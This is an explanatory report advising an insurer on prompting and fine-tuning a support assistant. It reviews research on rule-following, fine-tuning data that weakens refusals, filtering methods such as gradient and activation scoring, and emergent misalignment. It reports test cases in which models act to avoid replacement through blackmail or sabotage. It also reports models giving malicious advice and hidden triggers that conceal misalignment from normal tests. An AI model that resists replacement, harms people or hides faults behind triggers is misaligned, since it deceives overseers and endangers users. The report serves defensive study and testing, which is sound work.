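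Prompts work best when they are short. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules that software could check, such as word limits and forbidden words. These are the shares of answers that obeyed every rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
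| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

Some decline is inevitable, since every extra rule is another chance to fail. But if Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably as it did in the set of ten, it would have obeyed all 40 about 77% of the time. Formatting the rules as a list instead of plain text made little difference for most models. Moving them from the hidden instructions to the user's message helped two models and hurt two others.

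Business rules are harder to follow than word limits. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave 13 models 600 questions from companies' support systems, with instructions on tone, format and when to escalate. The best model, GPT-5, broke the rules 660 times, or 1.1 times per answer, and the worst broke them 1,330 times. Following the rules was also a separate skill from answering correctly. GPT-4.1-mini broke the rules 1,077 times but answered 86% of questions correctly, while o4-mini broke them 812 times and answered 78% correctly. The researchers work for Yellow.ai, a chatbot company. Newer models may do better.

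*SEQUOR* (2026) found that models gradually stop following even a single rule over a long conversation. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reports that drop as more than 11% over 50 turns, and more than 38% when several rules applied at once. An easy remedy is to repeat the rules at the end of the prompt, which raised compliance by 22 percentage points in an earlier experiment that Kutomanov describes.

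The insurer should probably start by putting its nine rules in the prompt and measuring the results. If the tone is still uneven, fine-tuning can teach the model a consistent one, but it costs more up front. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to imitate an author took 583 times as many tokens as prompting it. Even after fine-tuning, rules that change, such as which team handles complaints, should stay in the prompt.

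### Rules with reasons

A guide can state a rule alone, such as "Don't promise a phone call", or add the reason, "because customers stay at home waiting for it". A reader who knows the reason can see that the rule also applies to a promised visit.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, takes this approach. It generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it keeps. Anthropic says it wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to construct the rules itself, and to act well in cases the rules don't anticipate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar document that combines background values with explicit rules. Both texts state what the companies intend, and neither includes measurements of whether explanations work.

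Two studies with Anthropic researchers did measure it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, wrote three guides with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added reasons, and one added detailed subrules of about the same length as the reasons. They trained models on documents discussing a guide, then on examples of good behaviour. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovered that it might be replaced and had a chance to do harm to prevent this. Both longer guides reduced misbehaviour. The researchers also counted how often models twisted their own rules to justify harm:

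| Model | Rules only | With subrules | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

A smaller experiment shows why examples alone can be ambiguous. The researchers fine-tuned two models on identical chats expressing preferences for certain cheeses. One model had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and it later favored cheaper art and transport. The other had been trained on documents that attributed them to American values, and its political opinions shifted toward those values.

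*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that reasons help inside the training answers too. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of correct behaviour reduced its rate of serious misconduct in tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. In another training set, made of advice on ethical dilemmas, the most important step was having a model rewrite each answer after being given the relevant section of the constitution. The rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it.

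These tests involved blackmail and sabotage, so they don't show that reasons make an insurance assistant more polite. The studies also included the reasons in training rather than in a prompt. Still, a one-sentence reason takes little time to write and helps human editors with cases the guide doesn't mention. The insurer can copy the rewriting step by having a second editor check each finished reply against the rules that apply to it.

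### Scoring the answers

To test the guide, staff set aside about 200 customer questions before editing begins and don't use them to train the model or revise the prompt. The set should include questions from angry customers and mistaken customers, requests the model should refuse, and questions the documents don't answer. Staff then give the same questions and passages to the model without the guide, to the model with the guide in its prompt, and to the tuned model if there is one.

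Each answer gets a separate mark for each rule: pass, fail, unsure or not applicable. A person settles the unsure cases. The score for a rule is:

compliance = passes / (passes + fails)

Leaving out answers that a rule doesn't apply to can greatly change the measured compliance rate. Suppose 40 of the 200 questions call for a handover and the assistant handles 34 correctly. Its compliance is 85%, but counting the other 160 answers as passes would raise it to 97%. With only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 71% to 93%, so staff should add handover questions before comparing two versions of the assistant.

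Software should check whatever it can, such as sentence length and exclamation marks. A language model can mark the rest, but staff need to check its marks. Purpura and colleagues' grading model agreed with two human experts 82% and 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 94% of the time. Kutomanov cites a worse case, in which a grading model passed 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten instructions and a program passed only 21.3%. Staff should mark at least 50 answers by hand and compare their marks with the model's, rule by rule.

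Factual accuracy needs its own score, because a polite, short and well-sourced reply can still give the wrong age limit. Tripathi and colleagues classify answers as correct, unsupported by the documents, or declined for lack of information. The insurer should also record how often the assistant declines a question that the passages do answer, since a model can avoid errors by answering few questions. The insurer should delay a release over one unsupported promise of cover, but not over an occasional exclamation mark. Staff should ask some of the questions at the end of long chats, when models are less likely to follow the guide.

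## Harmless-looking fine-tuning data that weakens refusals

A fine-tuned model can follow every rule in the style guide and still refuse fewer harmful requests than before. Suppose a customer asks the insurer's assistant to write an invoice for repairs that nobody made. The original model would probably decline, but after training on thousands of polite and accurate chats, it may write the invoice, even though none of those chats mentions fraud.

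### The first experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found this effect with Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service and also tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model. Then they gave each model 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. These are the shares of answers that scored 5:

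| Model | Training data | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Deliberate sabotage does far more damage than ordinary data. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 openly harmful examples, the rate reached 91.8%. But the increase from ordinary data was uneven, and fraud and deception, which matter to an insurer, were among the categories where refusals weakened most consistently.

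He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tested whether a few examples could do most of this damage. They removed harmful prompts from Alpaca, picked the 100 remaining examples that most resembled harmful ones inside the model, and tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. "Inside the model" here means in its activations or in the changes that training would make to its weights. The original model had an attack success rate of 0% on 520 harmful requests. After tuning on different sets of 100 examples, the rates were:

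| Training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| The same kind of random sample, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Maths questions | 56.3% |
| Selected by changes to the weights | 66.5% |
| Selected by activations | 71.0% |
| Openly harmful | 65.8% |

The selected harmless examples, many of which were lists or maths questions, did at least as much damage as the openly harmful ones. The rewritten lists are especially informative because the researchers mainly changed their format. He and colleagues suggest that a model's safety training mostly affects the first few words of its answers. A refusal usually starts with something like "I'm sorry, but", while a list starts with "1." and goes straight into the answer. Training on lists may therefore make the model less likely to begin with a refusal.

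School maths had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on 100 random questions from GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, raised the attack success rate to 41%. Using the 100 questions least similar to harmful data instead lowered it to 19%, with almost the same accuracy on new maths problems. A model can therefore learn the task with less damage to its refusals, although these results come from tiny training sets and an old model.

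### Toxic language is a separate problem

Weaker refusals don't always come with ruder language. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tuned six small models on Dolly, passing over it once. Dolly has about 15,000 examples, so it is close in size to the insurer's 20,000 chats, and nobody put toxic text in it on purpose. The researchers then gave the models 2,400 prompts, many of which were designed to draw out abuse, and measured the share of toxic answers:

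| Model | After pretraining | As released for chat | After tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

One pass of fine-tuning on harmless data undid most of the improvement that developers had made to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after pretraining. Llama-2-7B showed no credible change, but in Qi and colleagues' tests, its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.6% to 12.1% after tuning on Dolly. The two teams used different training methods, so the comparison isn't exact, but a company that measures only toxic language could miss that its model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

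### Luck in a single training run

One measurement isn't enough either. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned two small open models five times each on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance elements of training. They then gave each tuned model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one version of a Llama model complied with 73% of them and another with 82%. Part of that gap may come from randomness in how the models choose words.

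A single tuned model could also give opposite answers to the same prompt. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one model criticised the user and refused on one attempt, but called the students "a danger to our nation" on another.

If the insurer removes some suspicious chats, retrains once and finds that the attack success rate has fallen from 30% to 25%, the drop could easily be luck. Training several times with the chats and several times without them would show whether the difference is larger than the normal variation between runs. Every open model that the researchers tuned on the published versions of Dolly and Alpaca became clearly less safe, so with data like this, chance affects how much safety a model loses more than whether it loses any.

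### Why content filters miss these examples

Suppose a customer asks how to stop pipes from freezing, and the agent replies with three numbered tips. The chat is polite, correct and free of personal details, so it would pass every check the insurer has run so far. But those checks examine only the text, and the text alone isn't enough to tell how training on it would affect a particular model's refusals.

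Better filters solve only part of the problem. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools over their 100 openly harmful examples. OpenAI's tool flagged 17 of the requests, Detoxify 6 and Perspective API 4. The team's GPT-4 judge flagged all 100 examples, so a stronger filter would have caught them. But neither the tools nor the judge flagged any of ten other examples, which contained nothing toxic but trained the model to put obedience first. After training on those ten, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 87.3% of prohibited requests.

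Examples that a filter rates as safe can even weaken refusals more than random examples do. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples that the guard model Llama Guard rated safest, then tested it on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests chosen to be difficult for fine-tuned models. The attack success rate was 67%, compared with 37% after training on 1,000 random examples. The ratings worked much better on Alpaca, where the attack success rate was 19% for the examples rated safest and 37% for random ones.

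Some of the data in these "harmless" collections isn't entirely harmless. One of the riskiest Dolly examples that Zhang and colleagues found explains how to fake a fever to miss school. A human reader would probably notice that one, but would see nothing wrong with a list of ways to stop pipes from freezing.

### The general compliance hypothesis

One explanation is that fine-tuning on examples that always give a direct answer makes the model more compliant in general. Training it to answer questions about pipes, for example, would also make it more likely to fulfill a request for a fake invoice.

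Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence of this in Llama3-8B's activations. They defined a "compliance direction" as the average difference between activations for answers that complied with harmful requests and activations for refusals of the same requests. They found a separate direction for harmfulness by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. After tuning on harmless data, the model's activations still clearly separated the two kinds of prompt, but those for harmful requests had moved much further towards compliance. The tuned model apparently answered harmful requests even though it could still distinguish them from harmless ones.

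A result from Fraser and colleagues fits this explanation. They had a small Llama model write its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on those answers. This weakened its refusals far less than fine-tuning on the original answers did. Training a model on answers it would have given anyway requires little change to its weights.

Catastrophic forgetting, a simpler explanation that Qi and colleagues mention, also fits the same result. New text may overwrite part of the earlier safety training without teaching the model to comply, and training on the model's own answers would again cause little change. The activation evidence favours the compliance hypothesis, but it comes mainly from one model and doesn't prove that the shift caused the harmful answers. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also argue that the risk of fine-tuning depends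 on both the content of the examples and the change in behaviour they teach.

Either way, a useful filter has to estimate what an example would do to the model.

### Scoring examples by their gradients

Training software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on an example. The software uses this list of numbers, called a gradient, to determine which way to adjust the weights. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also makes the model more likely to produce the answer in the other. Gradient scoring uses this similarity to find harmless chats that would make the model more likely to answer harmful requests.

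He and colleagues used the following steps:

1. Collect a few harmful requests. Pair each one with an answer that complies and with a refusal. Ten requests were enough in their experiments.
2. Calculate the gradient for each pair, then average the gradients for the compliant answers (g_harm) and for the refusals (g_safe).
3. Calculate the gradient g for each example in the training set, using only the first ten tokens of the answer.
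4. Give each example a score:

score = g · g_harm − g · g_safe

5. Sort the examples by score. The researchers tuned models on the highest-scoring examples to measure the damage, but a company would remove those examples before training.

The dot means that the software multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds the results. Imagine a model with only two weights, where g_harm is (2, −1) and g_safe is (−1, 2). A chat with the gradient (3, 1) has a dot product of 5 with g_harm and −1 with g_safe, so its score is 6. A chat with the gradient (−1, 3) has dot products of −5 and 7, so its score is −12. Training on the first chat would make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, so the insurer would remove it and keep the second. In practice, the software first scales the gradients to the same length, because otherwise the method favours short examples.

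The refusals are an important part of the scoring formula. When He and colleagues scored Alpaca using only the compliant answers, fine-tuning on even the 100 lowest-scoring examples raised the attack success rate to 53%. With the refusals included, the rate was 3.8% for the 100 lowest-scoring examples and 66.5% for the 100 highest.

### SafeTulu

Calculating a gradient for every example is slow, which limited early work to small datasets. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) made it fast enough for Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. A language model processes text through a stack of blocks, and the researchers calculated gradients only for the last four. They compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers and scored every example with a small model of 0.6 billion weights. They compared each example with groups of similar unsafe answers, taken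 from a collection of 43,469, instead of using refusals for contrast.

Scoring took about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. At that rate, scoring the insurer's 20,000 chats would take about ten minutes on one H100, or longer if the chats were long. The researchers removed the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3 and published the rest as SafeTulu.

They then trained models on the full dataset and on several versions with 20% removed. One version used a language-model judge that read each example and rated its content for safety. To test the models, they used an automated attack that adds a string of text to a harmful request and adjusts it until the model complies. The figures are average attack success rates over three training runs:

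| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Language-model judge | He and colleagues' scoring | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

On the three smallest models, the judge's choices made almost no difference, while SafeTulu reduced the rate by 7 to 11 points. This is good evidence that the gradients contain information the text doesn't. The models' scores on general knowledge, maths and programming mostly stayed close to those of models trained on everything.

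The advantage was smaller on the largest model. Removing random examples lowered its rate by 2 points, the judge lowered it by 3, and SafeTulu lowered it by 4.7. The models also remained vulnerable to a second attack, which asks several innocent-looking questions before making a harmful request. SafeTulu reduced the attack's success rate from 41.7% to 37.7% on the 8B model and from 43.0% to 36.3% on Qwen.

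Removing more data didn't always help. With Llama 3.2 1B, removing 10% of the data lowered the attack success rate to 33.7% and removing 20% lowered it to 30.3%, but removing 40% left it at 39.0%, about the same as with no filtering. Reddy and colleagues suggest that heavy filtering starts to remove examples that support safety. Even the 20% version removed 39% of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that contains refusals of harmful requests. An insurer that tries gradient scoring should have someone review the selected refusals before deleting them.

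### LARF and DataShield

Two other methods use activations instead of gradients. This takes less compute because the software only has to run the text through the model, without working backwards to find how each weight affects the error.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, call their method LARF. It first finds the layer of the model that affects refusals most. The software makes each layer's weights 10% or 20% stronger or weaker and counts how often the model then refuses harmless questions that it tends to mistake for harmful ones. In Llama3-8B, the 13th layer had the largest effect. The software then takes each training example's activations at that layer and calculates:

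score = similarity to unsafe answers − similarity to refusals

DataShield starts from the compliance direction. It estimates how far the answer in the training set differs, along that direction, from the answer the model would have given by itself:

score = (a_training − a_own) · v

Here a_training is the average activation for the training answer, a_own is the average activation for the model's own answer, and v is the compliance direction. Generating the model's own answer to every question would be slow, so the software replaces a_own with the activation at the end of the prompt.

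Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on 10,000 Alpaca examples using one graphics processor:

| Method | Signal | Time |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' scoring | Gradients for the first ten tokens of the answer | 3.5 hours |
| LARF | Activations at the layer that affects refusals most | 10 minutes |
| DataShield | Shift in activations towards compliance | 30 minutes |

They also removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples with each method, tuned models on the rest and measured attack success rates on DirectHarm4:

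| Model and data | Original model | No filtering | He and colleagues' scoring | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 17.8% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama3-8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 78.5% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 52.0% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 50.3% | 47.0% |

DataShield did best in all four rows, but its lead over LARF was often only a few points, and its own developers ran the comparison. The table has no column for random removal, so some of the improvement may come from training on 2,000 fewer examples. These studies include no published comparison of either method with SafeTulu's scoring, so it is hard to say which of the three works best.

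The gains were often smaller for specialised data. Li and colleagues tested LARF on programming, medical and maths data and compared it with a random baseline. Across three models, it lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 6 points for programming, by 0.5 to 5 points for medical questions and by less than one point for maths. Task accuracy hardly changed.

### How much risk remains

Even with the best filter in the table, Llama3-8B complied with 60% of harmful requests after training on Dolly, nearly five times the original rate. About 70% of the increase caused by fine-tuning remained, compared with about 14% when the same model was trained on Alpaca, so the result depends heavily on the data. The LARF paper says that filtering data can't fully prevent the loss of refusals and recommends combining it with safer training methods.

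The filtering tests also used small models. The main SafeTulu experiments used models with one to two billion weights, and the LARF and DataShield experiments mainly used models with seven or eight billion. These results don't show how much fine-tuning on such data would weaken a current commercial model's refusals, or how much filtering would help.

The insurer's edited chats, which pair a policy section in the prompt with a short reply based on it, resemble the low-risk examples in Dolly. Those were mostly classification tasks, requests to pull information from a text, and questions about a passage in the prompt. Brainstorming and open questions were more common among the high-risk examples. After Llama3-8B was trained only on the 1,000 Dolly examples that DataShield rated safest, its attack success rate was 2%, lower than the original model's. These results are encouraging, but none of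 the studies used an insurer's customer service chats, so the insurer's data could still weaken refusals.

Staff shouldn't turn such patterns into strict rules. The LARF and DataShield studies both found that risky examples had longer answers, but Reddy and colleagues found that the examples they removed were clearly shorter in six of the eleven largest parts of Tulu 3. They also noticed more failed attempts to run code and more arithmetic word problems among the removed examples, but they stress that they haven't shown that either weakens refusals.

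### What a company can do without the weights

A company that rents a model usually can't see its gradients or activations, so it can't run any of these filters. Zhang and colleagues describe filtering without this access as an open problem. If a prompt can produce a good enough style, the safest choice is not to fine-tune, because that leaves the developer's refusal training intact.

If the company does fine-tune, it can score its examples with a small open model instead. There is some evidence that this works. SafeTulu used one small Qwen model for scoring, and the filtered data also helped Llama and Olmo models. Similarly, the 100 examples that He and colleagues selected with Llama-2-7B raised the attack success rate against Llama-3-8B to 57%, compared with 26% for random examples, and against Gemma-7B to 49%, compared with 34%. But the scores might not transfer to a much larger commercial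 model. When Reddy and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow fault, one model's gradients sometimes gave misleading scores for another model's answers.

Adding refusals to the training set is simpler. Qi and colleagues mixed 250 examples of harmful requests and refusals into Alpaca, which cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, so adding more didn't help. That was still about four times the rate of 5.5% before fine-tuning. The insurer's own refusals, such as declining to discuss a neighbour's claim, may not have the same effect because they cover privacy instead of crime. The insurer should add some refusals of requests for fake invoices and scam emails.

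The insurer can also make the training answers closer to what the model would write anyway. Staff could give the original model the policy section and the style guide, ask it to draft each reply, and have an editor correct only what is wrong. This idea extends the experiment in which a model was trained on its own answers, but that study did not test edited drafts. Editors could also avoid numbered lists except where customers need to follow steps. If the fine-tuning service allows it, technical staff should choose a lower learning rate, so that each training step changes the weights less. In Qi and colleagues' tests, higher learning rates and smaller batches of examples generally weakened refusals more.

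Some providers may add their own safeguards. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, it complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original model. They took this as a sign that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service, but they couldn't see how these worked. Two years earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo had become much less safe after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. OpenAI is now closing self-serve fine-tuning, so its customers can't count on those safeguards for new models, and another provider may have none.

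The company should therefore give the original and tuned models the same harmful requests before release, and repeat the comparison on more than one training run. Fraser and colleagues paid $17 to $38 for each GPT-4o-mini run on about 14,600 examples, so repeated runs at that scale need not be expensive. The company should also tell the provider before it starts testing. OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for "Political Campaigning" partway through the experiments, almost certainly because of their test questions.

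## How wrong advice and hidden traits in training data spread

If the insurer fine-tunes a model on chats in which agents gave bad advice, the model will probably give customers similar advice. Training on wrong answers can also make a model give malicious answers about subjects that the training data never mentions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait, such as a preference, from another model's writing even though the text shows no sign of it. A reviewer who checks each chat for rudeness, secrets and style can miss both the wrong answers and the hidden traits.

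### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original data. In each example, a user asked for help with a programming task, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. When the researchers then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

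A misaligned model might suggest faking an invoice to a customer who only wanted to know how to pay for repairs, whereas a model with weakened refusals may write a fake invoice when asked.

Betley and colleagues trained two comparison models to find out what had caused the change. One learned from the same requests, but with secure code as the answers. The other learned from the insecure answers, but its users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned. The first result shows that training on code was not enough to cause the change. The second suggests that insecure code matters less than what it implies about the assistant, since an assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code appears to mean them harm.

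But the second comparison model was not entirely safe. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and worded their test questions like requests from a teacher, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

These percentages depend heavily on the test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study's best-known result, a misalignment rate of 20%, came from eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Models with similar overall rates can also misbehave in very different ways, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* when they measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception and sycophancy. They excluded questions on the subject of the training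 data, because a model trained on bad medical advice that gives more of it has simply learned its task.

### Wrong health, legal and financial advice

The insurer won't train its assistant on computer code, but the effect also occurs with advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this in eight subject areas, including health, law and personal finance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each area and three answers to every question: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

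Both kinds of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned in every subject, while correct answers did not. For example, when asked how to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. A reviewer would notice an answer that tells people never to see a doctor, but could easily miss one dangerous mistake in a technical explanation.

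To find out why this happens, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. The feature with the strongest effect responded to pretraining passages that quoted morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including harmful ones. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice makes a harmful character more prominent because such a character would give that advice, and the model takes on the character's other habits too. Domingues and colleagues say the explanation is still contested.

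Honest mistakes, such as an insurance agent quoting last year's age limit for water heaters, may be less dangerous as training data than advice written to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. The comparison with the security class also suggests that apparent intent matters. If so, chats in which agents deceived customers to make a sale are riskier than chats with outdated facts, although these experiments didn't compare the two.

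### How much bad data is too much

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions in sets of 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the data was subtly wrong health advice, but with insecure code they appeared only at 75%. For the insurer's 20,000 chats, those shares would be 5,000 and 15,000. The researchers warn that 25% isn't a safe limit, partly because deliberate poisoning can work with much less.

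The internal feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the data was wrong, although the models still gave no misaligned answers in the tests at that level. A company that runs its own model could monitor such a feature as an early warning.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* addresses the same question, but its conclusions contradict each other. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health and law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers correct. They describe the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data in three different ways:

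| Part of the paper | Answers about the subject itself | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Dramatically worse | No effect |
| Results | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Discussion | Steep drop | Harmful answers about ten times as common |

The descriptions of the graphs agree best with the results section. In finance, health and law, they show noticeable misalignment only above 75% wrong data, and for code they show none. The study also lacks an important comparison, a model fine-tuned only on correct answers. Its "100% correct" point is the original GPT-4o, so some of the apparent damage may come from fine-tuning itself. Two of the three researchers work for Invisible Technologies, a data-services firm with a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need very clean data.

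A percentage alone is also a poor measure of risk, because a small training set can do a lot of damage if nearly all of it is wrong. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were then misaligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the set, or 295 examples, had about the same effect. In the OpenAI study, 300 wrong answers among 5,700 correct ones produced no misaligned answers in the tests. The models and subjects were different, but correct examples probably counteract wrong ones. An insurer could therefore take a larger risk by training a separate model on 300 chats from one badly managed team than by mixing those chats into the full 20,000.

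Removing only some of the bad answers may not help much. When Paulo and colleagues removed a random 20% of the career advice, the misalignment rate barely changed. They then ranked the examples by their gradients, much as the methods for protecting refusals do, and removed the 20% that contributed most to the misalignment, which lowered the rate from 45% to about 40%. Removing the 20% that contributed least raised it to almost 55%, because the more damaging examples then made up a larger share of the set.

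A guard model can find some of this material. In a set that was half good advice and half bad, the guard model WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly. But the bad advice in that set was obviously unsafe, and a guard model can't detect an answer that misstates the insurer's ten-year age limit. Someone still has to compare each answer with the policy wording. This check is worth doing at any error rate, because wrong answers about cover will harm customers even if the model never becomes misaligned.

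### Faults that dilution can hide

Mixing bad examples with many good ones can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. They asked each model the same general questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in a Python program. The table shows the share of misaligned answers:

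| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Normal questions | With the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The GPT-4o models would have passed a normal test even when 90% of their training data was insecure code. But under the Python instruction, they still showed some misalignment when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

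The trigger can also be an everyday subject. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

The insurer's mistakes may be concentrated in the same way. If most of the wrong answers concern water heaters, testers should mention water heaters in questions about other topics, such as "My water heater burst and I need money quickly. Any ideas?" They should also use the same prompt layout as the training chats, since the layout could act as the trigger.

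A short period of training on correct answers can repair most of the damage. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it for 35 more steps of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced it to 0.5%. But the model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. An insurer that finds wrong answers about water heaters after training should therefore include correct answers about water heaters in the repair.

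The repair may leave some misalignment that normal tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to normal questions, but when the Python instruction was added, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. Even at that low rate, a chatbot with many customers could produce such answers regularly. If the insurer still has the original model, correcting the chats and retraining from that model is safer.

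### Stopping training early

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, published in May 2026, argues that emergent misalignment is less common than the first studies suggested and that companies can usually avoid it. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others did so in one run. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, which matters to companies that fine-tune large commercial models.

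The researchers also saved copies of the models during training, which lasted about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 without significant misalignment, which appeared only with further training. In five of the seven runs where misalignment occurred, stopping early could prevent it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

The researchers could not get suitable saved copies of GPT-4o from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default instead. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the task performance.

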